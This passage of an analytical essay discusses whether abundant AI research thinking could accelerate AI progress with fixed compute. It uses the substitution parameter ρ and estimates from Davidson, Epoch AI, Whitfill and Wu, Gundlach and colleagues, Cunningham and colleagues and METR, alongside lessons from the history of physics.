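Other physicists are mostly unconvinced. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* quotes Jonathan Oppenheim's view that the paper solves none of the serious problems. Oppenheim works on a rival theory, but others have raised specific objections. In a review summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT, one critic points out that Chandrasekaran assumes the laws are the same in all coordinates without showing that a consistent theory can meet this condition. The same condition helped to single out Einstein's equations in Lovelock's theorem. Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the amount of calculation, which he thinks would have taken years without AI.

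Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* reports that the paper covers only empty space and makes no prediction that anyone can currently measure. Even if the mathematics is right, physicists could not tell whether it describes nature. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) makes this point about any such theory, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Physicists already have several candidates for a quantum theory of gravity, including string theory, but no measurement that favours one of them.

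## What does the physics record imply for AI research that is short of compute?

If an AI company's supply of chips stopped growing while AI systems gave it a thousand times as much research thinking, its research would probably speed up, but nobody knows whether by a factor of two, thirty or more. The size of the speedup depends largely on the substitution parameter ρ, and estimates of it contradict each other. We can't estimate ρ from the history of physics, but that history does suggest where thinking is likely to save compute and why some expensive training runs would remain.

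### The substitution formula

Tom Davidson of Forethought and his critics at Epoch AI use the same formula from economics,

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of research, K the compute and L the amount of thinking, all relative to today. The two halves are weights, which Davidson sets equal for simplicity. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With compute fixed at K = 1, the pace then approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|), and no amount of thinking can raise it further.

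| ρ | Speed-up with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

These values of ρ give fairly similar speed-ups for a tenfold increase in thinking, so the benefits companies get from AI assistance today are poor evidence about what a thousandfold increase would do.

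Epoch AI's researchers proposed −0.4 in a post that Davidson quotes. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson reports that other estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

### Why Davidson expects weak limits

Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to machinery, so extrapolating to a thousandfold change is mostly guesswork. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one, a gain that would already exceed the ceiling of 5.7.

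Experiments can also come to need less compute. If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, they can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these never come to need less compute because the largest models keep growing. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet progress did not slow down. This is a good reply to the claim that such experiments are indispensable, but companies also hired many more researchers and bought far more chips in those years, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments.

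Davidson's last argument is that AI researchers have several ways to make progress and need only one that uses little compute. They might extrapolate from small experiments, generate better training data, or improve the tools and instructions that surround a finished model. In the formula with a negative ρ, scarce compute limits progress however much thinking is available, but Davidson thinks researchers would switch to whichever method makes the best use of abundant thinking.

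He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this range mainly on his judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that AI software could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year without new hardware.

### What five AI researchers expected

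Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle. They guessed that progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times faster.

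One interviewee expected ten years of progress in four or five years, while another expected 60 years of progress in three. By the formula, a 900-fold increase in thinking gives speed-ups of 2 to 20 if ρ is between about −1 and −0.07, a range that covers almost every position in the dispute. The comparison is loose because the interviewers let compute keep growing at its usual rate.

The five also disagreed about how much running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental work. One thought 5%, and another thought tenfold. The value of small experiments depends on whether their results hold for large models, and sometimes they don't. One interviewee pointed out that training a model on human ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

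### Two estimates from company data

The only direct attempt to estimate substitution in AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in all. Compute became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace thinking with compute, they should respond by buying far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured this response by σ, the percentage change in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is related to ρ by

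ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

so values of σ below 1 mean that there is a ceiling, and values above 1 mean that there is none.

They first treated compute as the input to research. In a second model, they instead used the number of experiments run at close to the scale of the company's largest AI models. These experiments became more expensive as the AI models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper.

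| Data or method | σ, compute as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages predicted from local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate for the first model, 2.58, corresponds to a ρ of 0.61, so abundant thinking could speed up research without limit. The second model's estimate of −0.10 is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking doesn't speed up research unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

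Whitfill and Wu say that their checks gave similar results, and the second model's estimates stayed below 1. In the first model, though, changing how they calculated compute prices lowered σ to 0.89, which implies a ceiling of roughly 300. The uncertainty range for σ still includes values above 1.

The data is also weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would matter little if the true one stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because a fixed fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never varies. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which suggests a very different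 fraction, though perhaps partly because the two figures count different things.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two models depends on whether researchers need large experiments to find better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide some evidence that they do need them. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved less than half of the compute, and about the same share at every scale tested.

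The transformer was the main exception. It needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest loss, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the scale of leading models in 2023 and combined it with their other estimates.

| Source of efficiency | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 times |
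| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| All other innovations considered | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

The first two depend on scale. They account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically, so that each doubling counts the same. Researchers with little compute would have gained much less from the same ideas, and could have overlooked an idea whose advantage appears only in large models.

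However, Gundlach and colleagues reached this conclusion by experimenting on models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. If such extrapolation is reliable, researchers can detect at least some scale-dependent improvements with little compute, by checking whether an advantage grows as small models get larger. Otherwise, the figure of 352 is unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the LSTMs might have done better with more tuning.

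In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho drew on an earlier version of these results to argue that previous forecasts had exaggerated the importance of research effort. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from using a few old ideas at ever larger scales. But he noted that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thought was easier to explain by better data. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%, within Davidson's range of 10–40%, though the two differ more in their reasons than in their forecasts.

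Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Extrapolating from past progress may therefore overstate how much a shortage of compute would limit them, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

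### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They also estimate whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their model, progress keeps accelerating only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

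The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

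The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Ho's best guess for software progress as a whole is ten times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Using ten instead of three lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain. But if much of this progress came from larger training runs, as Ho argues, research effort contributed less and the threshold should be higher.

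Cunningham and colleagues collect other measurements that AI companies have published. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. AI systems that do research therefore increasingly compete with experiments for the same chips.

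None of these figures can be used to estimate ρ, because no company has reported varying the amount of thinking while holding compute fixed. Nor can the OpenAI survey, in which the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep its coding agents. By the formula, that answer implies that the agents multiply thinking by 1.4 if ρ is 0 and by 1.75 if ρ is −1, so it is consistent with either value.

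In July, METR came closer to a test by paying for increasing amounts of work by AI agents on one problem, speeding up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the problem needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that buying more of today's AI thinking soon stops helping, at least on this problem. But the result comes from a single run, and the agents' budget also paid for experiments, so it's unclear whether they ran short of ideas or compute.

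Cunningham and colleagues propose a better test, in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They admit this would be expensive.

### What physics can add

Estimating ρ for physics would require knowing how much faster physicists would have advanced with more or better thinking and the same instruments. We have only anecdotes, and averaging them would be meaningless because they differ so much. Physicists wrote roughly 500 papers trying to explain the LHC's excess of photon pairs, a signal that soon disappeared, but better ideas let them simulate merging black holes without any new measurements of gravity.

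Physicists have used reasoning to choose better tests and to learn more from old ones. For example, they used the argument that something new had to appear near 1 TeV to estimate how powerful a collider they needed, and Dirac's theory explained an old anomaly in how lead absorbs gamma rays. AI researchers could similarly learn more from each unit of compute by choosing more informative training runs and re-examining the records of old ones.

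The comparison with physics is limited because physicists often had to theorise before they could experiment. Nobody could have built a gravitational-wave detector in 1916, so theorists had decades to work on the waves without one. A machine-learning researcher can often train a small network faster than they can work out what it will do, so theory saves little there. Large training runs are more like the LHC, since few organisations can afford them and a bad choice is expensive. Theory is therefore most valuable for predicting the results of large runs from small ones, as μP does for the step size.

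Theorists in physics did worst when they extended their ideas far beyond existing measurements, as in the SU(5) prediction of proton decay. AI researchers usually extrapolate over much smaller ranges and can check their predictions at intermediate sizes. But they lack anything as well tested as the gauge symmetries that guided Georgi and Glashow.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to develop a model. The final run takes 10, in line with You's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. For illustration, assume that small experiments take 30 and that larger tests of 20 promising methods take 3 each, or 60 in total.

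| What theory achieves | Small tests | Large tests | Final run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Rules out half of the 20 methods | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Picks out the best method, which gets one large test | 30 | 3 | 10 | 43 |
| Makes every test unnecessary | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ruling out half the methods saves 30% of the compute, so the company could develop about 1.4 times as many models with the same chips. A perfect theory would allow ten times as many. Davidson could fairly object that better ideas would also make each model a larger improvement on the last, an effect the table doesn't include.

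The saving in compute is worthwhile only if the theory rules out the worse half of the methods. Tossing a coin for each method would save about as much compute but would discard the best method half the time. Researchers would occasionally have to test a few of the rejected methods to find out how reliable the theory is, which would use up part of the saving.

A company that knew its model's loss in advance would still have to do the final training run, because that run produces the model. Physicists who already knew the mass of the Higgs boson, by contrast, could have skipped some of their experiments. The final run is also the first full test of all the chosen methods together. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the compute savings from separate innovations and expected a combined saving of 21.7 times, but a model that used all of them saved only 7.9 times.
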